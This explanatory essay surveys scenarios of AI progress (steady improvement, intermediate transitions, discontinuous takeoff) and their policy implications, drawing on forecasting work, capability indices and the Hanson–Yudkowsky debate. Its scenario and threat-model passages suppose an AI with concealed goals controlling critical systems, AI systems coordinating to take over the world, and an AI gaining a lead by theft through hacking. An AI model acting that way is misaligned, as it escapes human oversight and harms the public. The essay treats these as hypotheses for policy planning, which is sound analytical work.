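# Scenarios of AI development and their policy implications: steady improvement, discontinuous takeoff and intermediate transitions

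## What an AI development scenario describes

An AI development scenario describes one way AI capabilities could change over the coming years, what would cause the change, and how it would affect the economy, security and government. Researchers, companies and officials write scenarios because they disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. Some expect AI to keep improving at about its past rate, some expect years of progress to fit into months, and others expect one project to leap far ahead of the rest. Under steady improvement, a government has time to watch, legislate and correct its mistakes, but after a sudden leap it may have to rely on whatever measures it already has.

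A scenario describes a path that AI development could take, without attaching a probability to it. A forecast does attach a probability to an outcome and a date, such as a 50 per cent chance that machines can do most paid work by 2040. A scenario might describe how AI systems take over most of the programming at one company, the company's next models arrive in half the usual time, its rivals fall behind, and the government learns of all this from the press. Each step has to follow from the ones before it, on assumptions that a reader can find and dispute.

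Military planners have long prepared for contingencies without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. They choose ones that are plausible, serious and demanding to prepare for, such as a war over Taiwan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and want governments to use AI forecasts in the same way. They wrote the review for RAND, an American policy research institute. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers checked it.

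People use scenarios instead of probability forecasts mainly because agreement on the probabilities is not in sight. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. In one tournament on existential risk, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on short-range questions) still disagreed substantially after months of structured argument. Few forecasts about advanced AI have come due, so nobody has a long record of accuracy. Scenarios are also more practical for policy. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't learn whether a given law would change that chance, but she can work through a scenario with and without the law.

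Scenarios still require judgements about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which paths are plausible enough to plan for. Sarma and colleagues, for example, think a long stagnation in AI is possible but leave that path undeveloped, largely assuming that investment and improvement will continue. Detail can also mislead, because each step a writer adds tends to make a scenario more convincing but can only make it less probable.

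### From Good's intelligence explosion to the arguments of 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic description of the most dramatic of these paths in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

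Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that a machine could design a better machine, but not how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last. It therefore helps to distinguish recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, from an intelligence explosion, in which that loop is strong enough to make AI progress accelerate sharply.

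Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before, and the first doubling takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on until some physical limit intervenes, and however many there are, they all fit within 24 months. If every doubling takes twelve months, capability grows at a constant exponential rate. If each takes longer than the last, growth slows, even though AI is still helping to build AI.

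Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes how AI might increasingly speed up its own development. A coding assistant does perhaps 1 per cent of the work of making a new AI; later systems do 2, 5 or 50 per cent; a system that can do anything a human can could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. These steps differ greatly in effect. An AI that does half the work instantly can at most double the overall speed if people must do the other half at their old pace. At 90 per cent the limit is tenfold, and it disappears only when people do none of the work.

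That is one reason some writers reserve the term recursive self-improvement for the far end of the scale. Sarma and colleagues put the threshold at AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development. In the broader sense, the loop already exists, since AI systems write code, help design experiments and supply training data for their successors. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

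The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wide audience in 1993 with *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He shifted its emphasis, arguing that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era and that people living before it could not foresee what came after. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. People later used the word "singularity" for incompatible claims, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, extrapolated existing technological trends to and beyond the arrival of superhuman machines. If that extrapolation works, there is no sudden upswing of the kind Good described, and the future is more predictable than Vinge thought.

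In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length over whether a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now classic definition of takeoff speed as the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work, and superintelligence far exceeds that level. The older vocabulary is still in use. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's view than to Good's.

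### Timelines, takeoff and diffusion

Altman's remark combines three matters that a scenario has to keep separate. Timelines concern when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff concerns how AI progresses around and beyond that level. Diffusion concerns how soon a capability spreads from the laboratory into use and changes the outside world.

A timeline means little unless its author specifies the level of capability it predicts, because small changes of wording can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly equivalent, was 69 years later, in 2116. At the near end of the range, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes Anthropic's model Claude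 Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI. Mollick's definition covers intellectual tasks on a computer and leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. Someone who dates AGI to 2026 and someone who dates it decades later may therefore agree about what today's models can do.

Takeoff is harder to define precisely, because Bostrom's interval has no exact start or end. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring it by real-world results, particularly the pace of progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. One "year of progress" is the average annual progress over roughly the last twenty years. Cotra then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and considers how many years of progress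 each later calendar year would contain.

People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI research, once fully automated, will accelerate itself and produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely advances. They expect this AI to then develop, in months, weeks or even days, technologies that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slow takeoff also predict a self-reinforcing loop, but they think it will start only once machines have automated the physical side of AI production too. In their view, progress will be more gradual and outsiders will see signs of it in the physical economy before a fully automated scientist exists, but the world will still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think automated science will only speed up research modestly or prevent a slowdown that would otherwise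 have come.

All of these people can accept 2028 as the date and still disagree about nearly everything that matters to a government. A country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on every other if that lead became a lead of centuries in weapons, but not if automated science only kept growth from slowing. Cotra guesses that this is how people who are relaxed about AI and people who are terrified of it have come to share short timelines. She offers no survey in support, but her guess would explain why the policy dispute has not shrunk even though expected dates have moved much closer.

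She acknowledges that how abrupt a takeoff looks depends partly on her choice of measure. A graph of physical technology shows the fast takeoff as a nearly flat line followed by a near-vertical rise, while a graph of AI systems' cognitive abilities shows the same events as a steep but smooth curve from 2026 to 2029. A measure based on physical technology already includes some diffusion, since somebody has to build the laboratories and factories.

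Timelines and takeoff are separate but related dimensions, and writers combine them in different ways. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines one combination, which, according to the essay, was the basis of OpenAI's strategy. Cotra observes that anyone who expects a slow takeoff should probably also expect it to start later, presumably because the same obstacles delay the start and slow the takeoff. The definition of AGI also links timelines and takeoff, because a forecaster who uses a less demanding definition will predict an earlier date for AGI and a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence.

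Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the diffusion of a capability: it first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is then deployed in widely used products; and it later begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The gaps between stages may be long, as they were in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, because software travels through existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself.

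Some effects begin before a model is widely used. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems matters from the day it exists, even if only its developer can run it. A labour ministry, by contrast, can usually wait for signs in the employment figures. The date a government should watch therefore depends on the harm it is concerned about.

### Two measures of capability

Describing progress as "on trend" or "above trend" requires a scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, points out that ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, make poor scales because models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years. It therefore combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

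Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and s the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities, and models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two to a common scale. The numbers are arbitrary in themselves: Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Differences do carry meaning, and in principle ten points represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

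Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about that older model, lists the best score in late November 2026 as 173. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Each new batch of results changes the fit, so comparing scores across editions takes some care. GPT-5.2, for example, has 153 points in a table from the summer of 2026 and 155 on the November page.

The index's main weakness is that it can be no better than the benchmarks it uses. Developers can train for particular tests, and success on tests does not necessarily carry over to a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,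 but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The other measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit, human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon fails about half the tasks that take skilled people five hours, and it may spend only minutes on each.

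METR's December 2025 evaluation gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The measure's main limitation at present is that METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a lower bound.

When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Both measures lean towards programming, and the index also leans towards mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on both measures, but cautioned that developers had focused on these fields, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

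## How scenarios of AI progress are classified

People mean several things when they call a takeoff fast or slow. One is how far a new model lies above the trend, which anyone can calculate on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Others are how much calendar time the change takes, whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, how much of the progress comes from AI improving AI, and how much the world has already changed when AI reaches a critical level, such as the ability to overpower human institutions. Because writers define these terms by different criteria, two of them can use the same word for nearly opposite expectations.

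### The five dimensions

AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, defines a discontinuity by its departure from trend. It extends the earlier trend to the date of the new advance and works out how many years of progress, at the old rate, the advance has skipped:

size of the jump in years = (observed level − trend level) / (trend progress per year).

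An advance that is on trend scores zero, however impressive it is. But the score depends heavily on which trend one extends. Technology advanced much faster from 1800 to 1900 than from 1700 to 1800, so a forecaster with only eighteenth-century data would have found the Industrial Revolution far above trend, even though it took generations. Hanson, who reads economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, could reply that this forecaster had extended the wrong trend.

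Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between AGI and superintelligence, setting the endpoint at an intellect vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. He thought that in a slow takeoff, institutions could react and people could test each version before moving to a more powerful one. In a fast takeoff, he thought much would depend on events inside the project where it began.

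AI will probably surpass people in some fields long before others, but both of Bostrom's endpoints assume that it reaches a given level in every field at once. The researcher Tobias Baumann therefore prefers to track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. He also allows for measures of time other than calendar time, such as "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. A practical difficulty with his measure is that very cheap AI could do much of the world's work but account for little of its revenue.

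Locality concerns how progress is distributed among developers. If every project improves its AI a thousandfold in a year, progress is extremely fast but not local. Hanson's objection to foom was mainly about locality. He accepted that an economy based on AI would grow much faster than today's, but doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a broad range of tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler doubts it too, because he expects AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services. He places self-improvement on a spectrum, from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself.

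Self-improvement is the hardest dimension to isolate, because a strong feedback loop could cause a departure from trend, a short takeoff and a local lead all at once. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates it more carefully than most. The essay describes part of a computer model from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), in which nodes represent disputed hypotheses about AI and links show how belief in one affects belief in another. Four outputs describe the takeoff: whether capability jumps without self-improvement, whether an intelligence explosion occurs, how fast the economy then grows, and whether many comparably powerful systems share the advanced capabilities.

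MTAIR defines a discontinuity as a very large, very sudden jump around the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (roughly what others call AGI) that is caused by something other than feedback. One possible cause is a missing component that makes all the others work. For example, software that is 99 per cent of the way to emulating a human brain presumably has nothing like 99 per cent of the brain's abilities. A jump could also occur because only a few breakthroughs remain and each covers much of the distance, or because developers have enough spare hardware to immediately run the first such system faster or in many copies. The project tentatively counts three major paradigms and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs in AI so far. It would call the remaining number "few" if there were at most two more paradigms and nine more smaller breakthroughs to come. The project hasn't settled on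 a way to define a breakthrough, so these numbers are little more than placeholders.

An intelligence explosion, by contrast, requires feedback. On the software route, improvements must not become harder too quickly, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that can't be sped up. On the hardware route, AI systems design better chips, which run more AI systems, which then design even better chips. Total capability could then explode even if no single system on a fixed amount of hardware became much more intelligent. Either route can follow a jump or begin without one, perhaps after a period of more ordinary growth.

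If there is an intelligence explosion, each doubling of economic output is assumed in the MTAIR model to take less time than the last. If there isn't, the economy settles into a new constant doubling time, estimated largely from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those precedents alone would put it at days to weeks. Someone can therefore deny that there will be an intelligence explosion and still expect the world economy to double within a month.

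I think the assumed link between explosion and economic growth is the least secure part of the model. It is directly relevant to the remaining dimension, which is how much the world changes beforehand.

 

In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, feedback in software runs its course before the physical economy has changed much. If an intelligence explosion comes soon, one commenter on the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* expects this order of events and doubts that world output would be growing by even 25 per cent a year before AI had become far superhuman. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines slow takeoff by growth in world output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.

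### Three types of scenario and four forecasters

In steady improvement scenarios, AI progress stays close to its past trend. Self-improvement may contribute, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of further advances. Many developers remain close to the frontier, and the world changes a good deal before AI reaches any critical level, because getting there takes years.

In an intermediate transition, AI progress becomes faster than the earlier trend. Progress that would have taken many years at the old rate takes months to a few years, usually because AI has begun to do much of the research, and no single advance explains the speedup. Locality can vary, since the leaders may accelerate together or one may pull away. Some change in the world comes first, though perhaps not enough to prompt institutions to act.

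In a discontinuous takeoff, one project jumps many years ahead of the trend before others can respond. The cause may be a burst of self-improvement or a single advance of the kind MTAIR describes. The jump is at first confined to that project, and the world just before it may look much as it did a year earlier. Yudkowsky's foom is the extreme case, complete within weeks or hours.

The table below combines MTAIR's summary of several well-known positions with *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki. The entries for Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who published a detailed AI scenario in 2021, come only from the wiki, which notes that he has several scenarios in mind.

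| | Large changes in the world first? | Sudden jump? | Intelligence explosion? | Economic growth | One project far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Yes | Ever faster, after complete doublings of about a year | No |
| Hanson | Yes | No | Probably not | Doubles every few weeks or months | No |
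| Kokotajlo | Yes | No | Yes | Not given | Yes |

Hanson is "slow" on locality and self-improvement, yet he expects the economy to double in weeks or months, faster than at any time in history. Christiano is "slow" on prior change and jumps but agrees with Yudkowsky that an intelligence explosion is likely. Kokotajlo matches Christiano in every column except the last, and that difference may matter more to a government than all the others. None of the four fits steady improvement. MTAIR's generic sceptic comes closest, expecting no jump, no explosion and an economy that takes years or longer to double.

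MTAIR and the wiki define a jump slightly differently. MTAIR means a departure from trend, while the wiki means that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. The wiki's definition is therefore partly about locality. The wiki describes Kokotajlo's combination of a decisive advantage and no discontinuity as a little strange and possibly unstable. The combination makes more sense when locality is treated separately from departure from trend.

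### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Suppose the best score on a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of Epoch's index. A company then releases a model 30 points above the trend. By the formula above, the release is a discontinuity of 30/15 = 2 years. If progress returns to 15 points a year, the frontier stays two years ahead of the old trend.

Now suppose that no such model appears, but progress speeds up from 15 to 60 points a year. Without any jump, the index gains 30 points in six months, which would have taken two years at the old rate. After eight months it has gained 40 points, the same as on the path that began with the jump. After two years it has gained 120 points, compared with 60 on the path with the jump and 30 on the old trend, which puts the smooth path six years ahead of trend and the discontinuous path two years ahead.

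Many people would call the smooth path the "slow takeoff" because it has no discontinuity. One essayist objects to the term, having long taken "slow" to mean that the takeoff would last longer. The essayist weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would already be contributing to AI research along the way. In a sharp takeoff, developers may not apply AI seriously to that research until near the end. The essayist suggests the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but some commenters objected that "smooth" still sounds manageable. Others preferred to state the expected duration, as in "a months-long takeoff". That seems better, provided that the speaker also states the endpoints. Commenters also disagreed about what Christiano meant by "slow". One took it to mean about a year and a half, and another thought he had meant something more like five to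 ten years.

The example also shows how Kokotajlo's combination could arise. Suppose the second-best developer is always six months behind the leader. If progress speeds up from 15 to 60 points a year, the gap between them grows from 7.5 to 30 points. Epoch's early rule of thumb was that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the leader's time horizon would go from almost three times the follower's to 64 times. Nobody knows whether the rule holds over so large a range. Still, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and fall dangerously far behind in capability, even if no developer makes a sudden jump.

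### How governments and research groups sort scenarios

Official scenarios focus less on how takeoff happens and more on the conditions a government would face. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) starts from six uncertainties: AI capability, the distribution of models and access to them, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office scores each from 1 to 5 and combines them into five scenarios for 2030. It does not estimate how likely the scenarios are and assumes no policy response from the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario.

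The five stories follow three capability trajectories. In the first, progress slows, but AI still writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. In the second, recent progress continues until AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that might take an experienced worker a month or longer. In the third, automated research sets off rapid recursive improvement, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026.

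Two scenarios can share a trajectory but pose very different problems for a government. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability. In "Slow Burn", defences mostly hold, with a security score of 4, and few people lose their jobs. In "Open Frontier", openly available models nearly match the best private ones, misuse is widespread, and the security score is 2. The middle trajectory leads either to "Augmented Growth", an economic boom in which people still oversee most work, or to "Transformation Economy", in which unemployment is at recession levels and profits flow abroad.

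Only "Take-Off" follows the fastest trajectory, and it also gets the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Its leading AI has concealed goals and controls critical systems, while the United States and China race each other. A department that uses this set to test a policy against very fast progress must also test it against uncontrolled AI and an arms race. If the policy fails, the department can't tell which of them was the cause. Despite its name, "Take-Off" is closer to an intermediate transition than to a discontinuous takeoff, because decades of scientific progress happen over years and China remains close behind. None of the five scenarios has a single project gaining, within weeks, a lead that no one else can close.

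*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, has four simpler trajectories: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues consulted experts and extrapolated past trends, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to exclude any of the four. They also assign no probabilities. Their analysis uses information up to October 2025. In one version of the stall, AI stays at about its level at that time, but it has already moved past it. The best score on Epoch's index is now 23 points above that of GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level.

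This scheme classifies scenarios almost entirely by how far they depart from the trend, judged only by the position AI reaches in 2030. The label "accelerates" therefore covers both a single jump in 2029 and four years of acceleration, if the result is AI that broadly surpasses people by 2030. The upper three OECD trajectories closely resemble the British ones, but the two sets do not independently support each other, because the Government Office for Science consulted Hobbs as one of its outside experts.

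Locality plays a larger part in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in whether automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress plateaus, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. The choice between rapid growth and a plateau leaves out steady improvement at the past rate.

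In one of the endings, a jump in capability does not give one company a lasting lead. After a year of slowing progress, the leading company risks an enormous training run and gets an unexpectedly reliable AI agent. Within four months, another company has a rival model and releases it for anyone to download. Hackers then remove its safeguards. The advance is well above the recent trend, but the serious harm comes from the rapid spread of the capability.

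A longer list of parameters lies behind the two headline variables. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 and kept nine as its core set, each a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine questions allow 512 combinations, which the team reduced by discarding those it judged inconsistent, implausible or of little use. "Discontinuous take-off" was among the original 25, defined as a leading developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team left it out of the core set because, in its view, it mostly raises the chance of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. That reason overlooks another effect that would matter to the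 team's readers, which is that a legislature could do little in less than a month.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts by the outcome they predict. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or permanently loses power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many or most human tasks but leaves states and the basic structure of the economy in place.

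Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about the pace and extent of AI progress but disagree about whether AI's builders can keep control of it, a question that none of the five dimensions covers. Replacement is a much looser group. Its adherents typically expect slower progress, but Amadori and colleagues also include some essays by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who both predict dramatic advances within a few years. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. The classification is useful for predicting how governments might react, since a state that expects dominance has a motive to stop its rivals by force, but it is much less useful for predicting how quickly AI will improve.

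### Where the three types blur

Whether a change looks like a jump or a change of slope depends on how often outsiders see new models. In the example of 60 points a year, suppose the company releases a model only every six months. The first release after the change scores 30 points more than the previous one, when the old trend would have added 7.5. The public sees a discontinuity equal to a year and a half of progress at the old rate, while the company's researchers have seen a steady climb. The apparent jump would be larger if the company kept its best systems private for longer.

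There is also no natural size at which a discontinuity becomes a discontinuous takeoff. A release two years ahead of trend is remarkable, but rivals may match it within months, whereas one ten years ahead probably puts the leader out of reach. Between these, the classification depends on how fast others can copy the advance, so locality matters as much as the size of the jump. The lower boundary of the intermediate type is arbitrary too. If the trend was 15 points a year, few people would call 18 an intermediate transition and most would call 60 one, but the definitions don't settle whether 30 counts.

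A harder case to classify comes from a commenter on the essay about "slow" takeoff, who imagines AI reaching superintelligence purely through larger training runs. In this scenario, training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations, and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about 3.3 times as many. The computing power used to train the largest models has been growing at least fourfold a year. If that continued, developers would get from the first to the second in about ten months, with no jump, change of slope or self-improvement. This counts as steady improvement if scenarios are classified by departure from trend, but the world would have less than a year between an economically transformative AI and a superhuman one. A government that prepared for steady improvement because the trend was unbroken would badly overestimate how much time it had.

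Another commenter on the same essay proposes to measure that time directly. The interval would begin when AI becomes capable enough for senior officials to realise what is coming, and end when a group of AI systems could take over the world if they coordinated. Governments could take unprecedented action during this interval, so its length determines what they can plan to do. The commenter admits that both ends are vague and depend on who is in office and how well institutions could fight back. Many people also doubt that AI will ever reach the endpoint.

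The idea becomes more usable if one applies it to a particular harm. A measure arrives in time if

date the harm becomes possible − date officials notice the danger > time they need to act.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears 45 points above today's best model, officials need three months to notice a change, and a new law takes another 18 months. If progress continues at 15 points a year, the ability arrives in 36 months, 15 months after the law takes effect. If progress smoothly accelerates to 60 points a year, the ability arrives in nine months, a year before the law. If a 30-point jump happens today and progress then returns to 15 points a year, the ability arrives in 12 months, nine months before the law. If the ability were only 30 points above today's best model, it would arrive immediately with the jump, or in six months with the acceleration.

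For choosing policy, then, response time is a better dividing line than the shape of the curve. It separates cases in which a government can legislate after seeing the danger from those in which it must have powers ready beforehand. It also allows for institutions speeding up, for example by using AI to inspect and test other AI. But it can't replace the three types of scenario, because it varies between institutions and depends on how AI progresses. The same trajectory may give a labour ministry years and a cybersecurity agency weeks, and estimating either figure requires a view of how AI will progress. The three types provide such views, along with the evidence that would support each: a stable trend, a rising slope, or signs that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the others.

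## The case for steady improvement

A trend that has held for years can break at any time, so anyone who expects steady improvement has to explain why the trend would continue. Robin Hanson argues from the economics of innovation that progress consists of many small gains, most of which developers copy or buy from one another. Eric Drexler argues from the way engineers build complex software, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from the time organisations take to change. Hanson fits the "steady improvement" label least well of the four, because he expects the economy eventually to grow at a rate most people would call explosive.

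### Many small gains

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool (reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). UberTool owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret, uses them to make still better tools, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

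The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team worked with its own inventions, yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI bewildering. Engelbart's tools only helped people think, so his failure is weak evidence about tools that could do the research themselves.

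Progress made up of many small gains is smooth because random variation averages out. If a year brings on average n independent gains of equal size, arriving at random, progress typically varies from year to year by about 1/√n of the total. With four gains a year, that is 50 per cent. With 10,000, it is 1 per cent, and no single discovery matters much. But smooth progress can still accelerate, so Hanson's argument is much stronger against a discontinuous takeoff than against an intermediate transition.

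According to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the dispute depends on the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking, meaning the general design of a mind. For a discontinuous takeoff ("foom") to happen, a team would have to find an architectural insight so powerful that its AI could then find more of them faster than all other teams combined. After a few weeks, that AI would have to know more than the rest of the world. Fast chips and code that can rewrite itself don't strengthen the case for foom, because every competing team has them too.

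Hanson thinks such insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from small improvements, and that improvements useful across many tasks are rarer and depend more on supporting work. Intelligence covers almost all mental tasks, so a single improvement to all of it would be extraordinary. He also relies on the experience of older AI researchers, who see most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. AI successes at the time seemed to come from cheaper hardware and from combining many contributions, as in Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program.

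Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since humans came to dominate the planet after a fairly small change in an ape's brain. Hanson attributes that domination to culture, which lets people accumulate one another's discoveries but brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made their ability to do so grow faster. Chimpanzees could not copy human culture or contribute to it, but people who adopted farming or industry late still gained a great deal.

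Hanson's evidence that content matters more than architecture, which came from Douglas Lenat's work, has held up less well. In the 1980s Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could modify its own methods, and concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which checks the debate's predictions, argues that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss Cyc, since modern AI systems don't need its knowledge. Hanson allowed in 2011 that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. Language models do fit Hanson's broader claim, because they need enormous amounts of text and computing power. But they get their content through a general method of learning, and it is hard to explain the success of one such method across so many subjects if architecture deserves little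 credit.

### Why a leader finds it hard to get away

Even a large improvement gives its inventor little lasting advantage if everyone else soon has it. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaked information and shared standards make copying easier. When firms need one another's products, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Firms that own shares in each other have more reason to exchange what they know. Legal barriers to sharing widen the lead, as do designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. These conditions can change, so a leader's advantage could grow if companies became more secretive.

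Suppose a hundred equally productive projects each find one improvement a year. Ninety-nine publish theirs, and the last uses everyone else's but keeps its own secret. It can use 100 improvements a year, against 99 for the others, so secrecy hardly helps. If AI makes the secretive project ten times as productive, it can use 109, a lead of about 10 per cent. If AI makes it a hundred times as productive, it can use 199 and advances about twice as fast as everyone else.

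A commenter on *Debating Yudkowsky* suggested that the first AI researcher better than any human might produce 10 or 100 times as many insights a week as the best person, and that its owner could gain a large advantage even if every insight was small. Hanson's argument still holds if rivals obtain similar AI researchers before the advantage has compounded for long, but it fails if they take longer. General studies of innovation can't establish how long a developer's lead would last.

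A leader might also gain by theft. Muehlhauser quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which the AI in a local explosion outdoes the rest of the world at "theft or innovation". Most innovation comes in small gains, which counts against an AI pulling ahead through innovation. It counts much less against one pulling ahead through theft, since one undefended weakness can give an intruder access to many computers at once.

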